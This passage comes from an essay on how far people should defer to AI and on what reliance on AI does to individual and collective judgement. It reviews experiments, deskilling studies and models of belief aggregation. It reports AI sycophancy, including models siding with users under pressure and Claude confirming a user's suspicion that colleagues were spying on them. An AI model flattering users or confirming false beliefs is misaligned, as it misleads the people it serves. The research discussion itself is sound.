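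Preemption seems even more attractive with such a system, because it never gets tired and can improve faster than a human expert. Lange adds that AI works without social or economic pressure, but that is doubtful for any system with an owner, as xAI's changes to Grok's instructions showed. But Lange also thinks three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

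An expert can overlook something that a layperson knows. For example, a homeowner may know that a plumber replaced the pipes last year, even though the city's records don't show it. If an AI has an excellent track record and hidden workings, users may assume it has already taken everything into account and not tell it what they know.

People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Human authorities sometimes show that they are unreliable by contradicting themselves or breaking the rules of their profession. Lange thinks AI gives fewer such signs, especially if it also chooses what its users read. This seems truer of a system that only returns a score than of Grok, which has contradicted itself in public.

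The last objection is that people who drop their own reasons may get no new ones in return. A doctor who accepts an AI's reading of a scan without knowing which features mattered no longer has any medical grounds for the diagnosis. If the patient's symptoms later don't seem to fit the diagnosis, the doctor has nothing to compare them with.

Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, in which the AI's answer is a strong reason but doesn't replace the user's own. In practice, users should defer by default, and hold back or reconsider in four situations:

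- The question lies outside the field in which someone has tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same kind of mistake.
- A human expert or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because a user who disagrees but has none of these grounds still has to give way. That fits the arithmetic about the houses. The main difference from preemption is that users must keep thinking to notice when an exception applies. Lange sees this as a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on a moral argument, because people can catch some of the AI's mistakes. Walters could have used the fourth exception in February 2015, because she had a test result from her own tap.

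But if Hardwig is right, laypeople often can't tell whether their own objection is good. Lange suggests they could put it to the AI and ask for a new assessment. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models with stock objections such as "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, but apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise sided with them in 85%. Even when a model explicitly apologised, it usually kept its claim, so laypeople need to read the reply carefully. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, whereas a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

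These objections contained no new evidence, so a model that gave way was responding to pressure. A friendly reply also doesn't mean that the model has weighed the objection. Users can learn more by asking which step of the argument their evidence affects. The experiment does not show how well models respond to an objection like Walters's, which came with a measurement.

Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve this default trust. The closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have passed clinical tests and let doctors question odd results. A general chatbot is harder to approve because it answers questions about almost everything. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) would allow trust in a chatbot for particular tasks where the user understands its limits. For instance, a researcher could use one to summarise articles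 they have already chosen, knowing that it won't verify them or find missing ones, and compare the summary with the originals. This is sensible advice for researchers, but many people who ask a chatbot about their health couldn't follow it because they have no originals to consult.

### Plausible text and tested answers

Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give a reason to think that a language model can't fill that role. They compare the way a model writes, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word, to a walk through a network of paths, where the well-worn paths are the most likely but nothing marks the true ones. Models start from text rather than from the world around them, as people do. They also say that models, unlike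 people, cannot notice that they don't know something and withhold judgement.

They call the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of claims "Epistemia". Users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it, and this would be true even if every answer were correct. They also argue that giving models search engines and other tools makes them more convincing without making them more knowledgeable.

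Some tools can reject a plausible answer. When a coding agent runs a program that looks right but contains a mistake, the program may crash. A formal proof faces a stricter test, since a small program, such as the core of Lean, checks every step. Suppose a language model writes 50 attempted proofs and Lean accepts one. The model may have been guessing, but the system as a whole has evaluated its guesses, so there is more reason to believe the accepted proof than that it looks plausible.

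Experiments can also show that a plausible idea is wrong, although someone or something has to design them well and interpret the results. Search is a weaker test. It lets a model base its answer on the work of people who have examined the evidence, but the model still has to choose which of them to rely on, and that choice can slant the answer, as seems to have happened with Grok's election recommendations.

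Marchal and colleagues expect AI agents to design and run more experiments on their own. They argue that a system can deserve trust if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it has beliefs. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible language but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person who has colleagues, instruments and institutions and a model that has been cut off from them. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, even though it doesn't see as they do, because they have procedures for using it and challenging the results. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore judge the whole practice, including who checks the model's text and who is responsible for it.

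Epistemia is still a good description of much everyday use, including most of Grok's fact-checks on X, which named no source. The wording of an answer also doesn't show how thoroughly it was tested. Readers can ask what would have happened if the answer had been false. If a proof checker would have rejected it or an experiment would have failed, the answer has passed a real test. If nothing would have caught the error, readers have only the model's general record to rely on.

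### What people can lose when the machine is right

Even an AI that never made a mistake could leave its users worse off in some ways, because they might believe the right things without understanding them. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle, which gives him excellent grounds for believing it even though he has no idea what it means. Zagzebski thinks people can reasonably accept moral beliefs on authority but can't acquire moral understanding through testimony alone. If a chatbot correctly tells someone that they should apologise to a friend, they may still not see what they did wrong, and may do it again.

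A chatbot can explain its answer, which a thermometer can't, and the explanation can be sound however the model produced it. Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking for one, because the reasoning a model displays is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. That is a good reason not to rely on the explanation to learn how the model works. But a reader who learns from a chatbot why running the taps the night before a water test lowers the lead reading can apply that to the next water report without help.

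People can also lose responsibility for what they believe. A doctor who can say only that the system recommends surgery may be giving the right advice, but can't defend it when the patient asks why. Since the model cannot take responsibility for its text, Cabitza and Colombo leave that responsibility with the people and institutions that use it. The doctor could defer to the system and still take responsibility by explaining why it deserves trust for this kind of scan and what would make them doubt it. Kant's complaint about people who pay others to think for them applies better to someone who can't give that explanation. But it would be unfair to hold people responsible for judgements they had no real chance to make, as when an official has to approve 400 AI recommendations a day.

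Understanding matters most for the beliefs people live by. Baril thinks that understanding one's moral and religious beliefs, and reaching them through that understanding, is an important part of living well. If so, a person who only wanted the answer could still lose something valuable by relying on a perfectly reliable adviser.

People may also lose their say in which questions matter. In 2014 Flint's emergency manager could have asked an AI how much the city would save by using river water, and received a correct figure with no mention of what the water would do to the pipes. Whether to ask about cost or children's health depends on what people care about, not on how accurate the AI is.

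An AI that sets its own questions would have much more influence. Marchal and colleagues describe future agents that choose which hypotheses to test, and others that reorganise archives and so affect what later generations can easily find. Even if every document were genuine and every answer true, people might never find the evidence that would have led them to ask different questions. Kant held that no generation has the right to bind later ones to a doctrine they may not question. The church councils he had in mind knew that they were laying down a doctrine, but an archive arranged by machines could narrow what people ask without anyone having decided that it should.

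## What reliance on AI does to people's own judgement

The lead pipe calculation assumed a person who judges each house before seeing the AI's answer and is right 70% of the time. Such a person is useful even when the AI is much more accurate. But people who consult AI every day might stop checking its answers, get worse at judging without it, or never learn how.

Discussions of AI often conflate three effects of relying on it: following its wrong answers, losing a skill, and never learning that skill. Suppose a newspaper's picture desk uses AI to detect faked photographs. An editor who prints a fake because the AI passed it has followed a wrong answer. An editor who used to spot fakes by eye, but now misses more of them when the AI is down, has lost some of that skill. A trainee who has only ever worked with the AI may never have learned it. Better AI would make the first problem rarer,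 but it could make the other two worse because people would have less reason to practise.

### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

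In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each tried seven puzzles. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 had ChatGPT on the same screen and were free to use it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. A later experiment repeated this online with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right.

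| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and the table also includes the puzzles where they didn't open it. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

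Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little or no checking. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of the work but keep thinking. However, they count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, even though the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who thought of 10 cents, asked the chatbot and got 10 cents back had some reason to feel reassured. People working alone failed more than half of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

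People with the chatbot still solved more of the puzzles overall, about 51% compared with 45.8% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. On these figures, they would have done no worse than people working alone even if the chatbot had been right only 36% of the time, provided they used it in the same way. So the experiment doesn't show that relying on AI makes people wrong more often.

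It does show that people are bad at noticing when the AI is wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. That matters for breaking news, where "I don't know" is often the best answer.

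Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. In an experiment with 485 people, frequent users solved 20.4% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, but 12.1% when they had 30 seconds for each. When people were given both rewards and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the right ones.

But reward and feedback helped people just as much when they had no chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, unrewarded participants scored about 12 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, and rewarded participants scored about 19 points lower. This difference may be due to chance, because each person tried only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that reward and feedback reduced the loss. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. People often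 don't get such feedback in everyday life.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who enjoy hard thinking, or who did well on a short reasoning test, solved more of the puzzles that the AI got wrong.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres installed a system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without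 it.

The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the roughly three months before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

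This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

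*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the colonoscope, which is when they do most of their looking. It is also unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

The doctors also seem to have been busier in the second period. They did 1,382 colonoscopies, 734 of them with AI, in about the time the first 795 had taken. Even that total excludes the first 100 at each centre after the AI system arrived. Doctors in a hurry might miss more growths whether or not they had ever used AI.

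If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been looking less carefully, since they probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Zhou cites an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when an AI was marking the videos. According to Scientific American, the researchers behind the Polish study think that constant exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. One of them, Yuichi Mori, says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Carelessness should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either can lead a doctor to miss an adenoma.

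Patients do seem to benefit while the system is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if the doctors in such trials were already used to AI, their unaided work may have been below their normal standard, which would make the AI look better than it is.

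### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and about half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

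| Final three questions, no help | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. Weak participants were therefore more likely to remain in the AI group than in the other group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

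Part of the gap between the groups in the second experiment comes from practice that the AI users missed. The comparison group had just done eleven problems by themselves, while most of the AI group had asked for the answers. Some AI users may also have lost interest when the help disappeared, especially as there was no penalty for skipping a question. Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues tested people straight away, so they can't say whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

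How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the hint-seekers may have been more motivated to begin with. The groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but three easy questions are a poor measure of how hard someone is willing to work.

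### Learning with an AI tutor

The adults in these experiments had learned fractions years earlier, so the experiments could not test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. Liu and colleagues describe two randomised trials from 2025 that studied learners.

Hamsa Bastani and others found that secondary school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide them through the work reduced the harm but did not remove it. This fits Krakauer's distinction between tools that build a skill and tools that replace it, and suggests that the harm a chatbot does depends partly on its design. André Barcaui found that undergraduates also did worse after using AI for their coursework, and that the effect lasted.

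A student who does worse after one course can still catch up the next year, unless the same thing happens every term. The greater risk is to skills that other skills build on. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can add fractions, but pupils who never master fractions can't go on to algebra.

### Telling real news from fake

The studies of fractions and adenomas did not test how people judge public facts. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, which asked 67 people to tell real news from fake over a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged four headlines with photographs, two real and two fabricated, and then discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Then they judged new items alone.

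The discussions raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points, but participants did not get better at judging by themselves. At the start of the last session, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on new items judged just after using the chatbot fell further, by 15.3 points over the four weeks, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

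Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but their evidence is weak. No group did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom or tiredness might explain the decline. More than a third of the original 105 recruits dropped out or failed attention checks. Participants also seemed to recover between sessions, which looks more like trying less hard after getting help than losing a skill.

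The safer conclusion is that a month of discussing fakes with an accurate chatbot did not measurably improve people's ability to spot them. This qualifies the hopeful results from the conversations with conspiracy believers, because a chatbot can correct a false belief without making the person better at judging the next claim.

Chatbots may teach people more when they ask guiding questions. People whose chatbot did this tended to spot more fakes alone afterwards, though they did slightly worse while talking to it. The researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so a result like this could easily turn up by chance, but it fits the result for people who asked for hints about fractions.

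### A chatbot that agrees

Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers in the chatbot, but in ordinary conversations the mistake often starts with the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic uses the term "reality distortion potential" for the risk that a conversation will give the user false beliefs, and grades it from none to severe. In a mild case, Claude might leave a mistaken statistic uncorrected, while in a severe one it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. Anthropic gives the example of someone who fears they have a rare disease because of very common symptoms. The grade is none if Claude replies that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and severe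 if it confirms without caveats that the person has the disease.

Other copies of Claude graded the conversations. A small model filtered out those where the question was unlikely to arise, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one graded the rest. It rated 0.076% of all conversations as severe, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily.

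The true rate could be quite different. When the researchers checked the larger model's grades against human ones, more than 95% were within one level. But on a four-level scale, a moderate case graded as severe would still count as within one level. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones, so grading even a small share of them as severe would noticeably inflate the count of severe cases.

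Claude seldom made things up in these conversations, and most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed (sycophancy). For example, a user might describe a few odd coincidences at work, claim that colleagues were spying on them, and ask whether they were crazy. Claude would reply with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user would then propose a bigger theory. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling.

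Epistemic vigilance offers little protection here because these answers don't conflict with anything the user believes. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts the same escalation when people reason with others who already agree with them.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret, for instance by sending a former partner a message it had written. But people who appeared to have adopted a false belief rated the conversation above average, as one would expect, since anyone who realised the belief was false would have given it up.

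User approval is therefore a poor way to detect this problem, and a company that trained a chatbot on approval alone might make it worse. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score Claude's answers during training and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage answers of this kind.

All of these figures describe potential harm, and the researchers did not measure actual harm. They saw each conversation separately and did not know what the user had believed beforehand or went on to believe. They often could not tell whether Claude was wrong, since a partner it calls manipulative may really be so. In 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, they found signs that the user had taken up a false belief, such as the words "you've opened my eyes". They consider this a minimum, because few people would return to tell Claude what happened next. But many of these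 users already held the belief when they came to Claude, and might have kept it if they had talked to a friend or to nobody instead.

### Solving a puzzle and judging a dispute

The evidence that people follow wrong answers from AI is strong, because Shaw and Nave randomised the AI's errors and got much the same result three times. Randomised experiments also show that people do somewhat worse just after losing a chatbot's help. It is much less certain that experts lose their skills, since the evidence comes largely from 19 doctors over one winter. Learners who practise with AI can end up knowing less, but it is unclear whether they catch up later.

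Nearly all of this research measures performance on a task. The puzzles have one right answer, and nobody has a reason to lie about it. The colonoscopy and fake news studies test whether people can recognise what is real, but only one patient or headline at a time. Sharma and colleagues studied beliefs about the world, but they graded the conversations rather than the users' judgement.

LeeAnne Walters's neighbours faced a harder problem. They had to decide whether to believe her or the officials, and work out who had a reason to mislead them. To measure that kind of judgement, researchers could give a random half of their participants a chatbot for several months while everyone followed a real public dispute. They could then take the chatbot away and present everyone with a new dispute with conflicting sources. They would need to record whom people trusted, whether they noticed that two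 reports had the same source, and what evidence would have changed their minds. The half without a chatbot would be essential for comparison, because many people judged sources badly before AI existed.

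## How one shared source of answers can lead everyone into the same error

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may have a friend who knows better, but the friend is less likely to catch the error if both asked the same chatbot. When a society relies on one source of answers, it can end up wrong more often even though each person is right more often than before.

### A hundred and one opinions

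Suppose 101 people have to decide whether a town's water is safe, and each of them is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because on average only about 40 people are wrong and it would take 51 to make the majority wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle in 1785. Now suppose that all 101 people copy one AI that is right 90% of the time. Each person does much better than before, but the group's accuracy falls from about 98% to 90%.

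The group also loses a warning sign. A close vote among people who judge independently suggests that the question needs another look, but if everyone copies the AI, the vote is 101 to 0 whether the AI is right or wrong.

The harm starts well before everyone copies the AI. If 20 people in a group of 101 copy it and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The 20 all give the AI's answer, so when the AI is wrong, at least 51 of the other 81 must be right for the majority to be right, which happens only about a third of the time.

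The AI's answer is still useful, because it is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. If five of these people independently agree, their answer is about 7.6 times as likely to be right as wrong, and if six agree, about 11.4 times. The group's mistake is counting the AI's answer 101 times. It could instead let everyone judge first and then count the AI's answer as five or six votes.

Real people don't make their mistakes independently, so 98% is too high. In early 2015 many people would have said that Flint's water was safe, but most of them were repeating officials who relied on samples from flushed taps. AI could reduce shared error in a town where everyone reads one bad newspaper, but increase it where people use many different sources. There are also several chatbots, which sometimes disagree, as Grok and Perplexity did on X.

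This arithmetic also leaves out the feedback loop in which people repeat AI's answers and developers train later AI on what those people write. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this loop mathematically, and their warnings differ because they make different assumptions about what people and AI contribute. Nobody has tested any of these models on a whole society.

### Whose beliefs the AI learns from

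Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI aggregator, a system that combines many people's beliefs into one answer and gives that answer back to them. They start from a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, and as long as everyone is connected, perhaps through others, they end up agreeing. The AI adds two equations:

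- The AI's next answer: a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)
- Person i's next belief: pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is person i's belief in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention person i gives to person j. The training weight αᵢ is the share of the AI's training that comes from person i, and βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The parameter ρ is how much of its old answer the AI keeps, so a low ρ means it updates quickly. Each person starts with one observation, and all the observations are equally reliable, so the best possible answer is their plain average.

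Suppose Denise and Carl each test the water under their street. Denise finds 10 parts of lead per billion and Carl finds 0. Each gives the two tests equal weight, so without AI both settle on 5, the best estimate they can make.

An AI now joins Denise and Carl. Its training gives Denise's beliefs 80% of the weight and Carl's 20%, perhaps because she posts more online. Its first answer is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, while Denise and Carl have talked and reached 5. If β and ρ are both one half, then in the next round Denise and Carl each average their 5 with the AI's 8 and get 6.5. The AI averages the same two numbers and also gets 6.5. Everyone now agrees, so the answers stop changing. Denise's test has ended up with 65% of the influence, although neither neighbour trusts it more than Carl's.

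This error comes from the training weights, so it is not a reason to avoid fast updating. An AI that updated more slowly would do more harm here. With ρ at 0.9, everyone would settle at 7.5, because the AI's skewed first answer would last longer.

Unequal training weights can also help. Suppose Denise talks more forcefully, so both neighbours give her test 70% of the weight and settle at 7 without AI. An AI that gives her test 30% and Carl's 70% would start at 3 and bring everyone to 5. But on a street where neighbours listen to each other equally, the same AI would pull them from 5 down to 4. To choose good weights, a developer has to know how people influence one another.

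The paper's theorem on updating speed is about developers who don't know this. It divides society into a majority and a minority, each talking mostly to its own side. If the majority is twice as large, its observations deserve two thirds of the weight. But if two people on the same side are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people on different sides, the majority gets about 78% of the weight, because each of its members has more contacts.

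Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that would make having an AI better than having none at every level of segregation within a certain range, however much each side relies on the AI. A range of such weights exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates faster than some threshold. A fast AI closely follows current beliefs, which already reflect too much influence from the majority, and it feeds that distortion back to everyone.

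The theorem shows that the developer of a fast AI can't guarantee it will make people more accurate without knowing more about the society. It doesn't show that a fast AI always makes people less accurate. The proof also requires the range of societies to include some very divided ones. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the range must include societies where contacts within a side are more than 40 times as likely as contacts between sides. That condition simplifies the proof and may be stricter than necessary.

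Giving the minority extra weight in training can do harm. When people rely only a little on the AI, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is very low or very high. Too much weight on the majority always does harm. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, too much means more than 80% of the training weight.

A separate result favours local AI aggregators. Suppose a fishing town knows about fish stocks and a farming town knows about soil. One AI learns about fish only from the fishing town, another learns about soil only from the farming town, and each town relies more on its own AI than the other town does. Both towns then have more accurate beliefs on both subjects than they would without AI. Replacing the two AIs with one global AI makes beliefs about at least one subject less accurate, because a single set of training weights can't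 give more weight to the fishers on fish and to the farmers on soil.

This result assumes that someone already knows who is well informed. In Flint, the officials responsible for the water were wrong about it, so a local, specialised AI that learned from their reports would have been wrong too. The model also gives uninformed people a starting belief of zero instead of no belief, so they pull the average away from the truth, which makes anything that ignores them look good. A modern chatbot can also draw on farmers for one question and fishers for the next, which the global AI in the model can't do.

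The model's weakest assumption is that nobody observes anything new after the start. Denise and Carl can't take another sample, so they have no way to discover that 6.5 is too high.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) find that a group in a model can get stuck on a wrong answer even if its members keep measuring forever. They call this lock-in, a state in which a belief is dominant and new evidence no longer changes it.

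The model has one AI and N − 1 people, who don't talk to one another. In each round, each person takes a new measurement, combines it with their earlier ones, and then adds in the AI's latest answer. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already includes their own measurements, and the AI makes the same mistake with their beliefs, which already include its last answer.

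Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. In a group of N, made up of one AI and N − 1 people, a one-unit rise in the AI's confidence makes each person more confident by λ₂. The AI then adds λ₁ times each person's increase to its own confidence, which raises it by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units even though nobody has learned anything. With 100 people and one AI (N = 101), small differences in trust change the outcome.

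| Trust in each direction | What comes back from one unit of confidence | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | Beliefs approach the truth |
| 0.10 | 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 | Beliefs approach the truth, but people are overconfident |
| 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | Beliefs lock in at a wrong value |

A trust of 0.1 is exactly the threshold. Below it, each repetition is weaker than the last, so all measurements eventually count about equally and the average comes out right. Above it, the repetitions grow stronger, and older measurements count for more than newer ones. With a trust of 0.11, the first measurements eventually count about 45 times as much as those made 20 trips round the loop later, so the new evidence people keep collecting has little effect on the average.

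In the theorem, "wrong" means anything other than exactly right, so the result is less serious than it sounds. By a rough calculation, the early evidence that dominates at 0.11 is still equivalent to more than a thousand independent measurements, so the group would usually settle very close to the truth. The model leaves out two conditions that would make the loop more dangerous. The early measurements may share a fault, as samples from flushed taps do, or the water may change after the group has settled on an answer.

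The threshold also depends on how the AI divides its trust among people. If it averaged 100 people, it would give each a weight of 0.01, and the loop could grow only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that AI does not get from people, work against lock-in.

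They also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion, scored from 0 to 1, on a question from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should be remembered as a failure for not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Another copy, posing as an expert, read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the rest then revised their views. On all four questions tested, the group converged near one end of the scale. On the Ginsburg question, opinions were initially split between two camps, with an average near the middle, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

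Averaging alone would have left the group near the middle, so the drift presumably comes from how this language model summarises and revises opinions. The copies also could consult only the supposed expert. The simulation shows opinions converging, but it can't show them becoming less accurate because the questions have no agreed right answer.

For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety also turned downwards after each of three model updates, as one would expect if new models feed people's own ideas back to them. For one of the updates, however, other measures of variety gave weaker or conflicting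 results. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures fell, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different things, for instance. People who ask about a narrower range of subjects haven't necessarily come to believe anything false.

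### Why better advice can leave a community knowing less

In both models, people have useful information but combine it badly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how people might stop producing that information.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People often learn both at once. For example, an engineer might track down a rare software fault to get her company's system running again. She also learns about that kind of fault, and may describe it on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Her post could help many other engineers, but she gains very little from it.

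If an AI agent fixes a fault for an engineer, she is better off that day, but nobody writes a post about the fix. Her choice is sensible, and so is that of every other engineer who does the same. The economist Thiemo Fetzer similarly argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that when people can get existing knowledge from AI without effort, they have less reason to retrace the steps that produced it. Retracing those steps is one way people find mistakes.

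General knowledge goes out of date, so a community has to keep replacing it. The model measures the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precisely people can estimate something that keeps changing. If E is the new information that everyone's effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes, next period's stock X′ is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

Suppose Σ² is 0.5. If a community starts with a stock of 1 and produces one unit of new information, it ends the period with 1/X′ = 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so its stock stays at 1. If AI leads people to halve their effort permanently, the stock falls and levels off at about 0.78.

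But people wouldn't keep their effort at that level. In the model, knowledge of a particular case is useless without general knowledge, so people gain less from studying their own case as the stock of general knowledge shrinks. They then put in less effort, which shrinks the stock further.

Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Once the stock is small, halving it cuts the reward for effort to about 71% of its previous level, while a quarter of the effort is enough to maintain the smaller stock. If the elasticity is 4, effort falls to that quarter (0.71⁴ is about 0.25). If the elasticity is higher, effort falls below the level needed to maintain the stock, which drains away.

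If the elasticity is above 4, a community that has lost enough general knowledge keeps losing it, and its stock falls towards zero. Once the AI's advice is accurate enough, this happens to every community, however much it knew at the start. If the elasticity is below 4, losing knowledge doesn't set off this collapse, but better advice still shrinks the stock, which approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection. As the advice improves, people's welfare first rises and later falls, because they eventually lose more from the shrinking stock of general knowledge than they gain from better advice on their own cases.

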